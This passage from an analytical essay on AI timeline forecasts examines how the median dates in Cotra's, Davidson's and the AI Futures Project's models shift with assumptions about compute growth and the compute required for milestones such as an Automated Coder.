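The two sets of forecasts also answer slightly different questions. The tournament asked about the retail price of a widely used processor, whereas Cotra allowed for large companies paying two to three times less. The tournament's question on algorithms covered only image recognition, and only until 2030, and Hadshar extended the answer to 2100. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 35% chance of enough compute by 2070, about nine times the probability they gave for transformative AI by then, so 2090 does not reflect what they believed.

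For these reasons, the exercise is good evidence of how sensitive the median is, but it gives little support to a date around 2090. Its result also depends on Cotra's compute requirements. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' growth rates would still be compatible with very early dates if the requirement were low enough. At 0.11 OOM a year, lowering the requirement by one OOM makes the median about nine years earlier.

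### Changing growth and the requirement separately

John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model also reports the separate effect of each of its two main changes. The first raises growth in effective compute from 2.5x to about 12x a year. The second lowers the requirement for full automation with 2022 algorithms by 3.7 OOM, from 10^36 to 2×10^32 FLOP.

| Settings | Full automation of the economy |
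|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

(The original date is for a single run with default settings. The median of Davidson's simulations was 2043. Crox's headline figure of around 2030 is an average over several scenarios.)

Each change saves fewer years once the other has been made. The lower requirement saves about eight years at the old growth rates and six at the new ones. Faster growth saves about five years with the old requirement and three with the new, because there is less compute growth left to speed up.

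The division rule gives an approximate check on the effect of the lower requirement. At 2.5x a year, 3.7 OOM takes 9.3 years, fairly close to the eight years in the model. At 12x a year, it should take only 3.4 years, but the model gives six. That implies average growth of about 0.6 OOM a year between late 2028 and late 2034, well below the 1.08 at which the updated model starts. This is probably partly because Davidson's model limits the share of computing power that developers can devote to training. The check is only approximate because a lower requirement in this model also brings forward the point at which AI speeds up research.

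Epoch AI's growth figures explain only about half of the move to 2030, though Astral Codex Ten credits the move to them. The other half comes from a change in the compute requirement, which Crox based on his estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and on Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes 6 OOM. Crox calls this change more debatable than the one in growth rates, and the starting percentage is hard to measure. His conservative scenario starts at 1% and widens the gap to 8 OOM, which raises the requirement to 10^35 FLOP.

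The review also argues that Cotra's choice between short, medium and long horizons turned out not to matter much, because the differences are small compared with the twelve OOM that AI has to cross. This is reasonable if growth stays near its recent rate. The medians for the short and long horizons are 5 OOM apart, which takes five years to cover at 1 OOM a year but 25 years at 0.2 OOM a year. How precisely a forecaster needs to know the requirement therefore depends on how fast compute is growing when the median falls.

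### One parameter in the AI Futures Model

Forecasts that don't use biological hypotheses can be just as sensitive. The AI Futures Model estimates when AI will reach a milestone called Automated Coder, at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally derived the effective compute required by extrapolating METR's measurements of AI's time horizon.

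According to METR, changing one of the model's 33 parameters can move the date of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", determines whether each doubling of the time horizon takes the same amount of effective compute as the previous one, or less. It is therefore an assumption about how much compute is required, although it looks like one about the shape of a trend.

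Suppose that the milestone is 15 doublings away and that the next doubling takes 0.4 OOM, roughly what a doubling time of four months implies at recent growth. If every doubling takes the same amount, the requirement is 6 OOM. If each takes 10% less than the last, it is:

0.4 × (1 − 0.9^15) / (1 − 0.9) = 3.2 OOM

With these diminishing steps, even an infinite time horizon would take only 4 OOM. The running example's growth path, at 0.2 OOM a year after the bend, reaches 3.2 OOM in early 2030 and 6 OOM at the start of 2041. A 10% difference between successive doublings therefore moves the date by almost 11 years.

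The AI Futures Project argues for shrinking steps because AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the measured horizon must at some point become infinite. A physicist commenting on the project's blog objected that any finite system has a finite horizon, and that an AI able to do ten years of human work would already be superhuman, so forecasters could keep a steady exponential trend and set a lower threshold. Kokotajlo accepted this as a reasonable view. The choices of trend and threshold partly offset each other, so changing only one can exaggerate the effect. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that when Kokotajlo switched to a steady exponential and kept his other settings, his date moved five years later, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of recent models, the same trend gave 2030.

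The 1/g rule explains part of the spread from 2028 to 2049. In Kwa's compute series, which approximates the model's own series after 2030, physical compute grows by about 5.5 OOM from the start of 2028 to the start of 2049. At the 2.6x a year assumed for the late 2020s, that growth would take 13 years, so slower compute growth adds roughly eight of the 21 years.

The rule doesn't hold exactly in this model, because growth depends on the compute requirement. If coding automation needs less effective compute, AI starts speeding up research earlier, which raises g before the milestone. Dividing the gap by growth along one fixed path would miss this effect, so the forecaster has to rerun the model.

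METR's simplified model is much less sensitive over the parameter ranges Kwa considers plausible. Its median stays before 2036 unless raising automation from 50% to 73% of research tasks takes more than about 37 times as much effective compute. Setting β, which governs how quickly new ideas get harder to find, as high as 0.9 still gives a median of 2034. Most of these dates fall in years when effective compute is growing by 0.7 to 1 OOM a year, so requiring an extra OOM delays them by 12 to 17 months.

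### Measuring the gap differently

The AI Futures Project has since moved away from time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that disagreement over the trend's shape could lead to vastly different predictions, and instead gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In a simple version of the method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the level for Automated Coder at 20x. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

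Disagreements about these numbers move the date much less. Raising the threshold to 32x, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. Lowering current uplift to 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, adds just under two years. Changing the gap by a factor of ten shifts the date by 17 months, and because the trend is short, slower growth in the 2030s barely affects the result. However, the simple method assumes a constant doubling time, and its inputs come partly from employee surveys that probably overstate the uplift.

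New evidence also moves a median less if the median falls before compute growth slows. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If compute grows by 1 OOM a year, that shift of a year and a half corresponds to a 1.5 OOM change in required compute. The same change would move a median in the 2040s by more than seven years if compute were then growing by 0.2 OOM a year.

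An adjustment that moves a forecast's median by only a year or two can move its 90th percentile by decades. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes how Lifland adjusted his results in December 2025 for possible mistakes in the model and for shortages of data. His median moved from late 2030 to mid-2032, and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one author made a similar adjustment, lowering the model's probability of Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.
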